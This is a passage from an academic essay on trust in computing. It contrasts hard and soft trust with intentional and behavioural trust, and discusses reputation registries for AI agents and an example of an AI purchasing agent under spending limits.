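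In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records, but no validation registry in use on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
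| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no feedback left after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, over half have never had a link to a file describing them. The identity registry reliably establishes who controls each agent's number, but nothing else. The number is a transferable token, so a buyer could presumably acquire an agent's good reputation along with it.

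The reputation registry has both of the weaknesses that Jøsang and Ismail set aside. An agent's owner cannot rate it from the account that controls it, but can open other accounts for almost nothing and rate it from those. Reviewers also don't have to have used the agent they are rating. The scores are hard to compare, since the standard lets people record star ratings, response times and revenue in the same field. Even ratings labelled "review" mix scales of 0 to 5 and 0 to 100.

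A single extreme value can badly distort a plain average of such numbers. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. The registry would accept a new record of about −155,000, which would bring that average down to zero. A beta score that counted each record as one good or bad outcome would fall only from 0.9994 to 0.9987 if one bad outcome followed 1,552 good ones.

The ERC-8004 specification does not recommend the plain average. It warns that fake accounts can distort the average, and leaves it to users to choose which reviewers to count and to other companies to build better scores. But Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for rating reviewers did not exist yet. They also found no significant correlation between the same agents' scores on different blockchains. If the scores measured how well an agent works, we would expect some correlation.

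*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal from October, tries to limit the damage without identifying the fakes. It points out that one top rating is enough to lift the typical rated agent above a score of 90 on each of the three blockchains, and that scores do not limit how much a buyer's agent might then pay. It would cap payments according to how much exposure honest agents have accepted. If honest agents are together willing to risk $100 on a group of agents that one swindler secretly controls, the limit stays at $100 even if the swindler adds a thousand more agents to the group and has them all praise each other. Buyers would still need another way to find out which agents do good work.

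## Whether verification and control replace trust

A cap on payments protects a buyer whether or not she trusts the agent she is paying. Technical checks may protect people in the same way, and if so, hard trust may not be trust at all. The argument has three steps:

1. To trust someone is to depend on them when harm is possible, with little or no use of control.
2. Verification either removes the possibility of harm or supplies the control.
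3. Therefore, to the extent that someone has verified another party, she does not trust it.

Control can take the place of trust. McKnight and Chervany give the example of a supervisor who watches an employee by video camera, and so depends on the camera rather than on the employee. They also quote the political scientist William Riker, who wrote in 1971 that a powerful man need not trust others "because he can coerce them instead".

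The second step extends this to technology. A company might let a laptop onto its network only after attestation has shown what software the laptop is running. The company then relies on the signed report, much as the supervisor relies on the camera, and does not need the employee's word that he has installed nothing dangerous.

Such a check may not be a form of control. McKnight and Chervany define control as trying to secure an outcome by influencing someone. The camera does this if the employee knows about it, but a browser that checks a certificate influences nobody. *Trust and control* uses a broader definition, which covers both influencing people not to break the rules and preventing damage after they do. Refusing a connection when a certificate is invalid is closer to preventing damage. Under the narrower definition, verification can replace trust only by removing the possibility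 of harm, which few checks can do.

### What a check leaves unchecked

For three years, the FBI and the Australian Federal Police owned and ran AN0M, an encrypted phone app that criminals used around the world. According to *FBI/AFP-Run Encrypted Phone* (Schneier, 2021), the police could read every message, and police organisations announced 800 arrests. A technical check could have confirmed that the app encrypted its messages, but not that its operators were acting in the users' interests.

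Checks on people have similar gaps. Jensen, in *The Importance of Trust in Computer Security*, notes that a system can check whether someone may open a file but has little control over what she does with it afterwards. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden both had authorised access to the American secrets they leaked. Employers may investigate a new recruit's finances, criminal record and past jobs, but they use the results only to decide whether to hire her. Her access then depends mainly on her job, not on how trustworthy she seemed.

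Verification also depends on whatever does the verifying. Jensen argues that before a server can safely accept a request from another computer, it has to trust that computer's hardware, startup software, operating system and administrators, and any outside authority that vouches for them. One such authority, the Dutch company DigiNotar, failed in 2011 after intruders used its systems to issue false certificates. Reading a program's source code is not enough to verify the program. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, can add malicious instructions to harmless code.

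Security engineers therefore call a component "trusted" if the system is no longer secure when it fails. Such components "can hurt you", as Gollmann (2006) explains in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*. A component is trustworthy if there is evidence that it will not fail. Attestation starts from "roots of trust", such as a security chip. The industry group that developed them defines them as components that must behave as expected because nobody could detect their misbehaviour.

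The supervisor likewise now depends on the camera instead of the employee. In *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002) argue that control requires new forms of trust, such as trust in the control itself or in whoever operates it. The supervisor could install a second camera to watch the first, but he would eventually have to depend on something he had not checked.

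This shows that some dependence always remains, though not necessarily that trust does. A laptop owner who has never heard of its security chip relies on the chip without having accepted any risk. A security officer who knows the chip could be faulty and is still fairly comfortable using it is a much better example of trust.

### Checking and trusting at once

Suppose the supervisor keeps the camera only because his insurer requires it. He never looks at the recordings and would be just as comfortable if it broke. He is willing to depend on the employee even though a means of control is in place. To find out whether he trusts the employee, we should ask what he would do without the camera.

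Restrictions do not imply distrust either. Gollmann gives the example of organisations that work together on a research project and share only the files the project needs. They may trust each other completely and see no reason to share the rest. Control can even increase trust. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that it sometimes makes the other party more willing or more effective, although it can also do the opposite. A trainee surgeon may operate better with a senior colleague in the room, or may become so nervous that she operates worse.

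McKnight and Chervany's model makes trust hard to separate from control. They exclude from trust any willingness to depend that rests on the power to punish, but they also hold that contracts and regulations can make people more willing to depend, through system trust, and contracts work partly because people can sue. Perhaps they mean only that the trustor must not hold the power herself. In that case, a customer can trust her bank when outside authorities vouch for its website, but a company that runs its own attestation check cannot trust the laptop. This distinction seems odd, because both depend on a valid signature.

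A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Verification replaces trust for the property it verifies, if the person would not have been willing to depend on the other party without the check. The company may not trust the employee to keep his laptop free of malware, but may still trust him not to sell the files he opens on it.

### Gligor and Wing's theory

In *Towards a Theory of Trust in Networks of Humans and Computers*, Gligor and Wing (2011) ask how a person can trust information she receives over the internet. They distinguish computational trust, which holds between devices, computers and networks, from behavioural trust, which holds between people and organisations. Someone reading a Wikipedia page needs both, since she depends on the computer that hosts it and the person who wrote it.

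Gligor and Wing simplify the problem by assuming that the channel is secure, private and always available, and that nobody can break in at either end. The remaining problem is the sender. Suppose Alice sends Bob a solved sudoku. He can check it in a minute or two, then use it if it is right and throw it away if it is wrong, so it makes no difference to him if she is incompetent or malicious. Gligor and Wing call this isolation, and conclude that Bob does not need to trust Alice.

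Isolation requires that the message be worth more to Bob than the resources used to check it, and that the check cover every property of the message that could harm him. He also needs protection in case Alice never replies, which matters if he has turned down other offers of help while waiting.

Bob can leave the checking to others. He can ask a second, independent expert, although this will not help if the two experts disagree, or he can follow the majority of a crowd of recommenders. Gligor and Wing count both as isolation, but Bob now depends on the second expert or the crowd, so he is trusting someone else instead. Recommendations are also a standard source of soft trust, so if the argument shows that hard trust is not trust, it may show the same about some soft trust.

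Wing (2013), in *Towards a Theory of Trust*, adds recovery and deterrence to isolation and evidence of trustworthiness, and describes the limits of each.

| Protection | How it helps Bob | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | He checks the message itself | Some messages are impossible or too slow to check |
| Evidence of trustworthiness | He has good evidence about Alice and her software | Proofs of correctness cover small systems and few properties |
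| Recovery | He can undo the damage | A bank can reverse a payment, but nobody can undo taking the wrong drug |
| Deterrence | Alice expects punishment if she cheats | Someone must be able to hold her accountable |

Isolation fails completely for some messages. If Alice sends a program, Bob cannot count on checking it, because no general method can determine what every possible program will do. Other messages can be checked in principle, but not in a reasonable time. Bob can easily confirm that a school timetable from Alice has no clashes, but if she tells him that no such timetable exists, he may have to rule out an enormous number of possibilities.

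Evidence about Alice has to cover more than her software, because a correct program can still pass on false information that somebody typed in, restart in the wrong state after a crash, or run with the wrong settings. Gligor and Wing therefore treat trustworthiness as a combination of correct software and trustworthy human behaviour. If Bob had conclusive evidence of both, he could accept everything Alice sent without checking it.

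When Bob can neither isolate himself nor feasibly obtain such evidence, he can benefit only by waiting for a reply that may never come and accepting it without checking it. Gligor and Wing call this "the act of trusting" and describe it as putting oneself at the sender's disposal without protection against being cheated. In Wing's version, a sender is "Trusted 100%" when the receiver has none of the four protections.

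This limits trust to the risks that protection doesn't cover, which awkwardly implies that Bob trusts Alice less as his evidence about her improves. In ordinary life, a long record of honesty is one of the best reasons to trust someone. Gligor and Wing partly avoid this problem because in their theory only conclusive evidence makes trust unnecessary, and because they want people to base their trust on evidence.

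#### The trust game

They illustrate the act of trusting with a game from behavioural economics. Two anonymous players, again Alice and Bob, start with $10 each. Bob can keep his money or send it to Alice. If he sends it, the dealer turns it into $40, so Alice has $50. She should then return half, leaving them with $25 each, but she can keep everything and leave Bob with nothing.

Bob stands to gain $15 or lose $10, so by the risk-neutral threshold from earlier he should send the money if he thinks Alice is more than 40% (10/25) likely to return half. Standard economic theory predicts that a selfish Alice would return nothing, and that Bob would therefore keep his $10. In the experiment Gligor and Wing describe, 14 of the 15 people in Bob's position sent the money.

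The people Alice cheated could then punish her. When it cost them $1 to take $2 from her, they took about $22 on average, and when punishment was free they took about $36. If a random device had made the decision to cheat, they took less than $4. Gligor and Wing infer that people's dislike of betrayal differs from their dislike of risk. Since nearly everyone had sent the money, the experiment is better evidence of how people react to betrayal than of what makes them unwilling to trust. However, Gligor and Wing also cite other research that treats the two aversions as independent.

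In their theory, behavioural trust consists of a person's attitude to risk, her attitude to betrayal, and her beliefs about whether others are trustworthy. Despite its name, it is therefore not an act of depending. Their "act of trusting" is closer to what McKnight and Chervany call behavioural trust, but stricter because it allows no protection.

The researchers also disagree about punishment. Gligor and Wing expect the threat of it to encourage trust, because people worry less about betrayal when cheats have something to lose. McKnight and Chervany regard relying on that threat as control rather than trust.

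### Thomborson's axiomatic and behavioural trust

Thomborson's *Axiomatic and Behavioural Trust* gives "behavioural trust" another meaning, a confident but uncertain statement about how someone or something will behave, such as "this seller will post the parcel by Friday". Axiomatic trust is an assumption an analyst builds into a model of a system.

| | What "behavioural trust" means | What they contrast it with |
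|---|---|---|
| McKnight and Chervany | Depending on someone in a particular case | Being willing to depend |
| Gligor and Wing | Trust between people and organisations | Trust between machines |
| Thomborson | An uncertain prediction about behaviour | An assumption in a model |

Security proofs need axiomatic trust. A proof might show that nobody without the password can read a file, however badly the users and their programs behave, provided that the hardware and the core of the operating system work as specified. The hardware and the core are "trusted" because the proof assumes that they work, so it cannot give a reason to believe that they do.

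The prediction about the seller will prove right or wrong on Friday, but an analyst questions an axiom only if it leads to a contradiction or observations clearly refute it. Thomborson compares this difference to Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. But an analyst can assume something in a model without depending on it. The analyst may assume that a chip works only to find out what would follow, whereas a company that stores its payroll on a machine with that chip could lose money if the assumption is false.

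Thomborson also gives some support to the argument from control. He defines trust as a system owner's unassessed expectation of benefit, and functionality as that expectation once she has assessed it. He defines distrust as an unassessed fear of harm, and security as an assessment of that harm. By these definitions, an owner who tests a product thoroughly trusts it less afterwards, even if it passes every test.

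Thomborson draws practical advice from this point. Evidence that a system can withstand attacks should help people who distrust it, because they fear something specific. It should do less for people who just don't know what to expect, and he suggests giving them a much simpler interface. He proposes that designers interview 25 randomly chosen people to find out which problem they have. The advice rests on a hypothesis about how people decide, which he invites others to test.

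### Nissenbaum on security and trust

Some proponents of online commerce hoped that access control, better identification and surveillance would make people trust the internet. Nissenbaum, in *Can Trust be Secured Online?*, replies that complete protection would give people certainty and safety but leave no room for trust. For example, someone in a room with a violent psychopath in shackles may feel safe, but she does not trust him.

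This claim is partly about what trust means and partly about how it develops. People come to trust someone by taking a risk and finding that he does not let them down. If he never had a chance to cheat, they learn little from his good behaviour. Monitoring can also weaken people's own motivation to behave well. Nissenbaum quotes a review by Roderick Kramer, who reports evidence that people may lose some of this motivation when they think something external controls their behaviour. In *Online Trust, Trustworthiness, or Assurance?*, Cheshire also draws on experiments to warn against relying too heavily on security and assurances online.

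The camera example shows how this might happen. After a year of recordings, the supervisor knows how the employee behaves on camera, but not how he would behave without it. An ordinary plant controller does not behave differently when an operator watches the gauges, so her observations are good evidence of how it will behave when she is away. Nissenbaum deliberately leaves out trust in hardware and software, and the argument gives us little reason to check machines less.

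Nissenbaum also argues that security does too little. Firewalls keep out intruders but don't stop respectable companies from tracking people's browsing and collecting their personal information. The worry about perfect safety is therefore less pressing, since people remain vulnerable in many ways even with good security. Some security also helps trust develop, because identification, as Nissenbaum accepts, allows people to build reputations online.

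### The engineer's reply

Many engineers would like to replace trust. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, observes that many accounts of online reputation present trust as desirable, while people who analyse security protocols usually treat it as a substitute for certain knowledge. The legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Nissenbaum quotes, likewise called trust "merely an imperfect substitute for information". A customer who sends her card number to a shop to buy shoes gains nothing from having to trust thieves on the network not to steal it.

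On this view, engineers should minimise the number of components that can hurt people and gather evidence about those that remain. Gollmann would rather they did this without using the word "trust". He notes that a "trusted computing base", the set of mechanisms that enforce a computer's security policy, requires trust but does not guarantee it. Jensen concludes nearly the opposite, that security models should make their assumptions about trust explicit, because hidden assumptions are likely to fail when a system moves to a new environment, such as the global internet.

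The engineers are surely right about thieves, but reducing the need for trust has drawbacks. Gligor and Wing warn that isolation can be cumbersome and expensive, and can encourage mistrust. Nissenbaum adds that a perfectly safe internet would restrict what people could do and whom they could meet. *Who Must You Trust?*, an article for computing professionals, says, "You must have some trust if you want to get anything done."

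Safeguards can also give people more freedom. Gligor and Wing compare them to George Westinghouse's air brakes, which let trains travel faster safely. A buyer who knows she can get a refund may try a seller she has never heard of. At first she may depend on the refund rather than the seller. But the seller could still have cheated her, so each parcel that arrives gives her some reason to trust the seller, which she would not have gained by staying away.

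## How behavioural and intentional trust relate to hard and soft trust

A buyer who orders from an unfamiliar seller is first willing to depend on him (intentional trust) and then does so (behavioural trust). Her reasons may be technical, such as a valid certificate (hard trust), or social, such as other buyers' reviews (soft trust). One purchase can therefore involve both pairs of terms, but intentional and behavioural trust do not correspond to hard and soft trust.

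The simplest way to match the two pairs is to treat behavioural trust as hard and intentional trust as soft. Software can observe, record and, if necessary, block a specific act, much as it can check a certificate. A general willingness to depend on something seems to rest on judgement, as a reputation does. Both pairs also seem to contrast something that is yes-or-no with something that comes in degrees. A certificate is either valid or not, and the buyer either clicks "pay" or doesn't, but her willingness and the seller's reputation can range from low to high.

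No one seems to have defended this match in print, so it is best to treat it as a proposal. Blasch, Jøsang and colleagues come fairly close in *URREF Self-Confidence in Information Fusion Trust*. They discuss systems that combine reports from machines and people, and associate "confidence" with machine data, which researchers can evaluate objectively, and "self-confidence" with people's mostly subjective judgements of their own reports. They also use Jøsang's distinction between reliability trust and decision trust. But they do not equate either contrast with the one between acts and willingness. Decision trust is the closer of Jøsang's two kinds to an act, but they hold that it can exist between two people as well as between a person and a machine.

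Other authors' distinctions conflict with the proposed match. *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications* (2024) treats trustworthiness as a set of objective characteristics of a technical system, and trust as people's "subjective behavior or beliefs", which groups acts with beliefs. Gligor and Wing use "behavioural trust" for trust between people and organisations, so a reader who started from their work would probably match it with soft trust, the reverse of the proposal.

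### Why the match is tempting

The argument for the match is mistaken because observing that someone depends on a party does not verify that party. Suppose a security camera films a restaurant customer handing her car keys to a man in a valet's uniform. The film is excellent evidence that she depended on him, but it doesn't show why. If her only reason was the uniform, her trust was soft. Nagarajan and Varadharajan name hard and soft trust after the kind of evidence behind them, so neither label depends on whether anyone has acted yet.

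The word "behaviour" adds to the confusion, because it can refer to either party's actions. Behavioural trust is the trustor's act of depending on the trustee, while soft trust often rests on what the trustee has done, such as delivering parcels on time. When Xiong and colleagues observe that a standard for digital identifiers establishes identity but not "behavioral reputation", they mean the trustee's record of conduct. A quick reader could mistake behavioural trust for a kind of soft trust after reading such a sentence.

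The proposal also assumes that intentional trust is general, but under McKnight and Chervany's definition it is not. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey that applies their model to artificially intelligent agents, classifies a general willingness to depend on such agents under disposition. So even if general willingness were always soft, intentional trust might not be.

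### Four cases

All four cells in this table are filled because behavioural trust can be soft and intentional trust can be hard.

| | Hard grounds | Soft grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural trust | An accountant logs in to her bank after her browser has checked its certificate | A programmer runs a tool because her colleagues recommend it |
| Intentional trust | A company has a policy of admitting any device that passes attestation | A photographer is generally willing to use one camera maker's products |

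The accountant could lose money if she typed her password into the wrong site, so logging in is an act of depending. Her grounds are hard if she would stop at a warning from the browser, because the browser's check is then part of her reason for going ahead. If she would click through the warning because the page looks familiar, her trust is soft, even though the browser ran the same check.

The programmer's case refutes the first half of the proposal. She ran a tool that could delete her files, and this act is observable, since her computer may record to the millisecond when she started it. But she ran it only because two colleagues like it, which is a soft ground for trust.

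The company's policy is a less clear example. The company is willing to admit suitable devices before any of them tries to connect, which might not happen for a month, so it has the willingness without the act. But McKnight and Chervany define trusting intention as directed at a particular party, and the policy covers any suitable device. It isn't quite a situational decision to trust either, because that disregards the other party's attributes, while this policy depends on one of them. Suppose instead that the network manager is willing to admit one particular laptop, now in a drawer, provided that it passes attestation when somebody takes it out. She has intentional trust towards that laptop, and her grounds are hard.

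The photographer example is also too broad, because "generally willing" could cover every product the maker sells. In a narrower version, she is willing to use the maker's new lens at a wedding on Saturday because her last three lenses from that maker have never failed. If the couple cancel, she will not use the lens, but she was still willing to.

With these adjustments all four cases hold, so the two distinctions are logically independent. Intentional and behavioural trust are the trustor's willingness to depend and her act of depending, while hard and soft trust differ in the kind of evidence she has for depending. Baltes and colleagues similarly describe trust as an attitude of the trustor and trustworthiness as a property of the trustee. A certificate and a set of reviews are both evidence about the trustee, and the trustor can respond to either with willingness, an act, or neither.

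The two distinctions are logically independent, but the four cases they produce need not be equally common. An automated gateway checks a certificate and admits the device a moment later, so its log will contain many acts based on hard grounds and no record of anyone's willingness to trust. People choosing a plumber presumably show the opposite pattern, with plenty of advice from neighbours and few technical checks. Someone who worked only with gateway logs could easily mistake acts and hard grounds for the same thing. They would have to count cases from several settings to find out how often the two occur together.

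Trust in a single case can also have both kinds of grounds. The games company in Nagarajan and Varadharajan's example weighs a player's certificate and his reputation before deciding whether to admit him, and Krishna and Varadharajan also combine hard and soft trust. In these models, hard trust can't be the act of admitting someone, because the company would then have to admit the player before deciding whether to admit him.

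### Whether hard trust is system trust

A more promising proposal matches hard trust with system trust and soft trust with trusting beliefs. System trust is a belief in impersonal structures, such as certificate authorities and attestation schemes. Trusting beliefs are beliefs about the other party, such as those a buyer forms from a seller's record. In McKnight and Chervany's model, both make people more willing to depend, so this proposal has the advantage of treating hard and soft trust as causes of the intention to depend.

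Hexmoor, Wilson and Bhattaram (2006), in *A theoretical inter-organizational trust-based security model*, offer some support. They observe that users of hard security often implicitly trust the mechanism itself. Someone who sets permissions on a file, for example, trusts the computer to respect them. In soft security, they argue, trust is the mechanism that controls access. In their model, an agent shares sensitive information only with agents it trusts enough, and its trust in another agent is its estimate of the probability that the other will preserve its welfare. Implicit trust in a mechanism resembles system trust, and an agent's estimate about another agent resembles a trusting belief.

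But Hexmoor and colleagues note that administrators of hard security trust users to keep their passwords secret and not to collude. Hard security therefore also depends on beliefs about people.

Another difficulty is that system trust is a belief, and software can apply a hard check without holding one. A simple gateway opens a connection if the hash in a laptop's report matches one on a list, without estimating how careful the people who wrote the list were. The belief often belongs to the administrator who installed the gateway, but the gateway will keep admitting laptops after she stops trusting the list, or after she has left the company and nobody remembers that the list exists.

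Some programs do have something like beliefs. *MITRA* (2012), a model of how software agents reason about trust, separates trust beliefs, trust intentions and trust acts. An agent uses its raw observations to form beliefs about how trustworthy others are, combines these beliefs with strategic considerations to form an intention about how to behave towards them, and then acts. Nagarajan and Varadharajan also define trust in a certifier as a belief in its honesty and competence, which their software stores as a set of numbers. The gateway therefore shows only that a hard check can work without beliefs, but this still means we cannot define hard trust as a belief in structures.

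Attestation is harder to reconcile with the proposal, even when the trustor is a person. If a network manager reads that a laptop is running unmodified software and concludes that it will behave predictably, she has a trusting belief based on a hard trust mechanism. Her belief is not system trust, because it rests on a fact about the laptop itself, and McKnight and Chervany specifically exclude the trustee's own attributes from system trust.

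The proposal goes wrong in the opposite direction with reputation. A reputation is a judgement of one party, but the platform that collects and displays reputations is an impersonal structure. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) describes reputation as both a source of information and a "social control mechanism" that encourages cooperation and deters abuse. A buyer who has never read a seller's reviews may still assume he will behave because one bad review would drive customers away. Her belief is about the platform rather than his character, so this is system trust on soft grounds.

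Recent designs for markets of AI agents make reputation even more like a safeguard. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents stake their reputation as collateral in financial transactions, so an agent that defaults damages its reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes a mechanism in which an agent instead stakes money in proportion to the volume of business it handles, and forfeits the money if it misbehaves. Both arrangements work much like a deposit, although the first relies on a soft record and the second on money that software can seize.

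Once we separate the kind of evidence from what the evidence is about, there is room for all these cases.

| | Evidence about the trustee | Evidence about the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Attestation shows that a laptop is running approved software | A buyer verifies that a payment program releases her money only after a signed delivery receipt |
| Soft | Past customers recommend a seller | Past customers report that the marketplace gives prompt refunds |

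Evidence in the left-hand column mostly produces trusting beliefs, and evidence in the right-hand column mostly produces system trust, whichever row it is in. The second proposal is right that hard and soft evidence can both make people willing to depend, but wrong to assign each kind a single route to that willingness.

### An AI agent that buys supplies

Suppose a dental practice lets an AI agent order its gloves, masks and cleaning fluid. Payment companies are already preparing for such purchases. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) lists Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October.

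The agent signs every order with its own key, and the practice's payment system checks the signature. The agent got 190 of its last 200 orders right. The practice manager lets it spend up to $500 per order without asking her, and on Tuesday it buys $320 worth of gloves while she is busy with patients.

| Item | Label | If we change it | Which trust changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed identity | Grounds for hard trust | The key expires | Hard trust lapses until somebody renews the key |
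| Past record | Grounds for soft trust | The agent starts getting more orders wrong | Soft trust should fall |
| Spending limit | Intentional trust, with a control above $500 | The manager raises the limit to $2,000 | Intentional trust rises |
| Tuesday's purchase | Behavioural trust | The cupboard is full, so the agent buys nothing | No behavioural trust that day |

The labels apply if the manager chose the arrangement freely and feels reasonably secure about it. The complications arise because each change affects the remaining items.

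#### The signature

When the key expires, the payment system refuses the next order. The purchases stop, but the manager can keep her intentional trust, since she may be as willing as ever to depend on the agent once somebody renews the key. Her 200 past orders are still on file, but they are less useful because nothing technical now connects them with whoever is sending the new order. In this respect, soft trust needs hard trust. *The Agent Economy* describes the reverse dependence, in which an agent's cryptographic identity may be verifiable but its reputation determines how much others trust that identity. A signature from an unknown agent is therefore a fairly weak reason to trust it with a credit card.

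The manager would also want to know who is behind the agent, which the signature doesn't show. *Tempting the Agent* distinguishes an agent's protocol identity from its economic identity, and points out that ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering agents, provides only the first. Roughly, software can confirm which account controls the agent, but not who is behind the account and gains from what it does. A new owner could take over the agent's key along with its good record, as with a transferable registration.

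Something similar happens if the supplier replaces the model inside the agent and keeps the key. None of the four items in the table changes, but the record may no longer be a good guide to the next order. *The Agent Economy* suggests that agents could use watermarks to prove which model they run without revealing its details. This would be another hard check, and would mainly help the manager decide how much weight to give the soft evidence.

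#### The record

Suppose each correct order saves the manager $20 of her time and each wrong one costs the practice $180 on average. By the risk-neutral threshold from earlier, she should use the agent if its chance of getting an order right is above 180/(20 + 180), or 0.9. Its record of 0.95 is above that threshold, and she gains $10 per order on average. If it gets only 170 of the next 200 orders right, the rate falls to 0.85 and she loses $10 per order on average, even though the signature is still valid.

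Her willingness should fall too, but only if she notices. Until she changes the limit, the agent will keep buying, and the log will show the same reliance as in a good month. If someone asks her in the meantime whether she trusts the agent, she may truthfully say yes.

She chooses her own limit, even with the record in front of her. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history and trust as the private threshold that a delegator sets for a given context. Another dentist could look at the same 190 correct orders and refuse to let the agent buy anaesthetic, because a mistake would be much more serious. *The Agent Economy* proposes separate reputations for separate types of task, so that an agent's success with gloves would not raise its score for drugs.

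The boundary between hard and soft evidence also moves as more of the record can be checked. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that blockchains should make specific claims auditable rather than make trust unnecessary. A claim about a payment can be linked to a transaction, and a claim about a service to a signed delivery receipt. With such receipts, the manager would have technical proof that the supplier had signed for 200 deliveries. She would still rely on her staff's opinion of whether the gloves fitted, and no signature could verify what she infers about the next order from the last 200.

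A stranger can score higher than a party with a record, depending on how the designer treats missing experience. In Nagarajan and Varadharajan's model, a company that has no experience of a player counts the missing experience as complete belief. The company's direct belief in the player from the earlier example was 0.57, but a stranger with the same certificate would score 0.82. If the practice used this rule for its purchasing agent, the supplier could improve the agent's standing by deleting the agent's history, at least until other customers' reports came in.

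#### The spending limit

Raising the limit to $2,000 changes how far the manager is willing to depend on the agent, but not the signature or the record. It need not change the next purchase either, if the practice needs another $320 worth of gloves. The manager can also raise the limit without good reason. If a mistake in a larger order costs $780 on average and a correct order still saves only $20, the agent would have to be right 97.5% of the time for her to break even. At 95%, she would lose an average of $20 per larger order.

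If the limit were lowered to $200, the agent would have to ask before making Tuesday's purchase. If the manager then read the whole order before approving it, she would rely on her own reading to make sure it was correct, like the programmer who checks every line of an assistant's code.

The $500 limit is a form of control, although it is the item people are most likely to call hard trust, because the payment system enforces it. Hard trust requires technical verification of something about the party or arrangement that one depends on. The limit provides no such evidence about the agent, since it would block a $501 order however good the agent was. It reflects how much the manager is willing to leave to the agent and protects her from orders above that amount.

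Organisations can set such limits by formula. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes graduated authority, in which agents with low trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with high reputations work with minimal intervention. If the practice adopted this system, each run of good orders would raise the cap, so soft evidence would lead directly to more delegation. If the manager still felt uneasy about the higher cap, it would reflect the formula's output and not her intentional trust.

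#### The purchase

If the agent buys nothing on Tuesday, only the act is missing. The log would not show a more awkward change, in which the purchase goes through as before but the manager has spent the morning checking the order against her stock. In that case, she relied on the agent only to save her some typing and on herself for everything else.

*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) splits trust into trustworthiness, which sums up an agent's history into a potential for depending on it, and "kinetic" trust, which is about how often one monitors it. Someone who trusted an agent completely would not monitor it at all. Since mistrust takes work, the paper treats trust as fundamentally an economic matter. If the manager takes three minutes to check an order, checking all 200 takes ten hours, and checking every tenth order takes one hour. A drop from ten hours to one would be better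 evidence of behavioural trust than the number of purchases, although she might also have cut back because she was short of time.

This split doesn't match the one between hard and soft trust either. The agent's history is soft evidence, but the manager could decide how often to check based on that history, a hardware attestation, or the owner's instruction to spend less time checking.

### What the confusion costs a designer

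A designer who equates hard trust with behavioural trust may fix the wrong problem when people do not use a product. Suppose dental practices stop using the purchasing agent because it once ordered 40 boxes of masks instead of 4. If the designer thinks that stronger verification produces more use, she may spend six months moving the agent's key into secure hardware. Customers would then be more certain that the agent is genuine, but not that it will order the right quantity. Conversely, if customers stopped because someone had impersonated the agent, displaying good reviews will not reassure them.

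A designer who thinks of willingness as inherently soft may also leave it out of the software. If the manager's $500 limit exists only in her head or in an email to her assistant, nothing stops the agent from spending $5,000. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* suggests linking claims about an agent's wallet to a permission policy, which records in advance what the owner is willing to allow so that other software can check an order against it. The policy should record at least the spending limit, though it doesn't have to record how secure she feels.

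The confusion can also put the strongest checks in the wrong place. According to Xiong and colleagues, ERC-8004 lets verification scale with the value at risk. Clients' ratings may be enough for a cheap task, while an expensive one may call for hardware attestation, cryptographic proofs, or having the work repeated by parties who lose money if they get it wrong. If the designer associates hard checks with individual acts, she will apply them to each purchase and let the manager set the limit based on a few reviews. But an agent that places 40 orders a month at $500 each can spend $20,000 a month. The decision about the limit puts more money at risk than any single order, so it should be verified at least as thoroughly as the purchases.

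After something goes wrong, designers need to know which item failed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls for audits to distinguish an agent's failure to carry out a task from a malicious instruction, so that the right party is held liable. A bad purchase by our agent might come from a stolen key, an unreliable model, an overgenerous limit, or an instruction from the manager to buy the wrong gloves. If the log records only "trusted transaction: yes", nobody can tell which of these happened. A more useful log would record the result of the signature check, the version of the record the system consulted, the limit in force and who set it, and whether anyone reviewed the order.

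### What the confusion costs a researcher

For researchers, the main danger is varying both the source of trust and the way they measure it in the same comparison. Suppose a team wants to know whether certificates or reviews do more to make people trust purchasing agents. It pairs hard trust with behaviour and soft trust with intention, so it measures the effect of certificates on purchases and the effect of reviews on stated willingness. If reviews have the larger effect, they may matter more than certificates, or it may only be easier to change what people say than what they do. The team cannot tell which explanation is right from these data, and recruiting more participants would not help.

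A better design would vary the grounds for trust independently and measure both responses in every participant. With 400 participants, the team could assign 100 to each of the four combinations of identity (verified or unverified) and record (good or poor). Each participant would set a spending limit and then decide whether to let the agent place a real order with money they could lose. The team could then see whether a verified identity raises the limits people set, the number who allow the order, or both, and whether it has any effect when the record is poor. It might well have none, since proof of identity may do little to reassure people if the agent has a proven history of mistakes.

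Even with this design, an order does not automatically count as behavioural trust. Dekarske and colleagues caution that researchers have to analyse the whole situation first, so the team would also need to record how secure participants felt, whether they had a realistic alternative and how much they checked.

Literature reviews can also confuse different kinds of trust. Thomborson observes that the definition security theorists routinely use seems to have little in common with any of those in sociology and psychology. A reviewer who searched for "behavioural trust" would find both McKnight and Chervany's acts of depending and Gligor and Wing's trust between people, and might average results that concern different things. If she also classed every experiment with a certificate as behavioural and every experiment with ratings as intentional, her comparison of the two groups would mostly reflect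 which evidence each team had studied. She could avoid this by adding a column to her spreadsheet and coding each experiment twice, once for the participants' grounds for trust and once for what the researchers measured.
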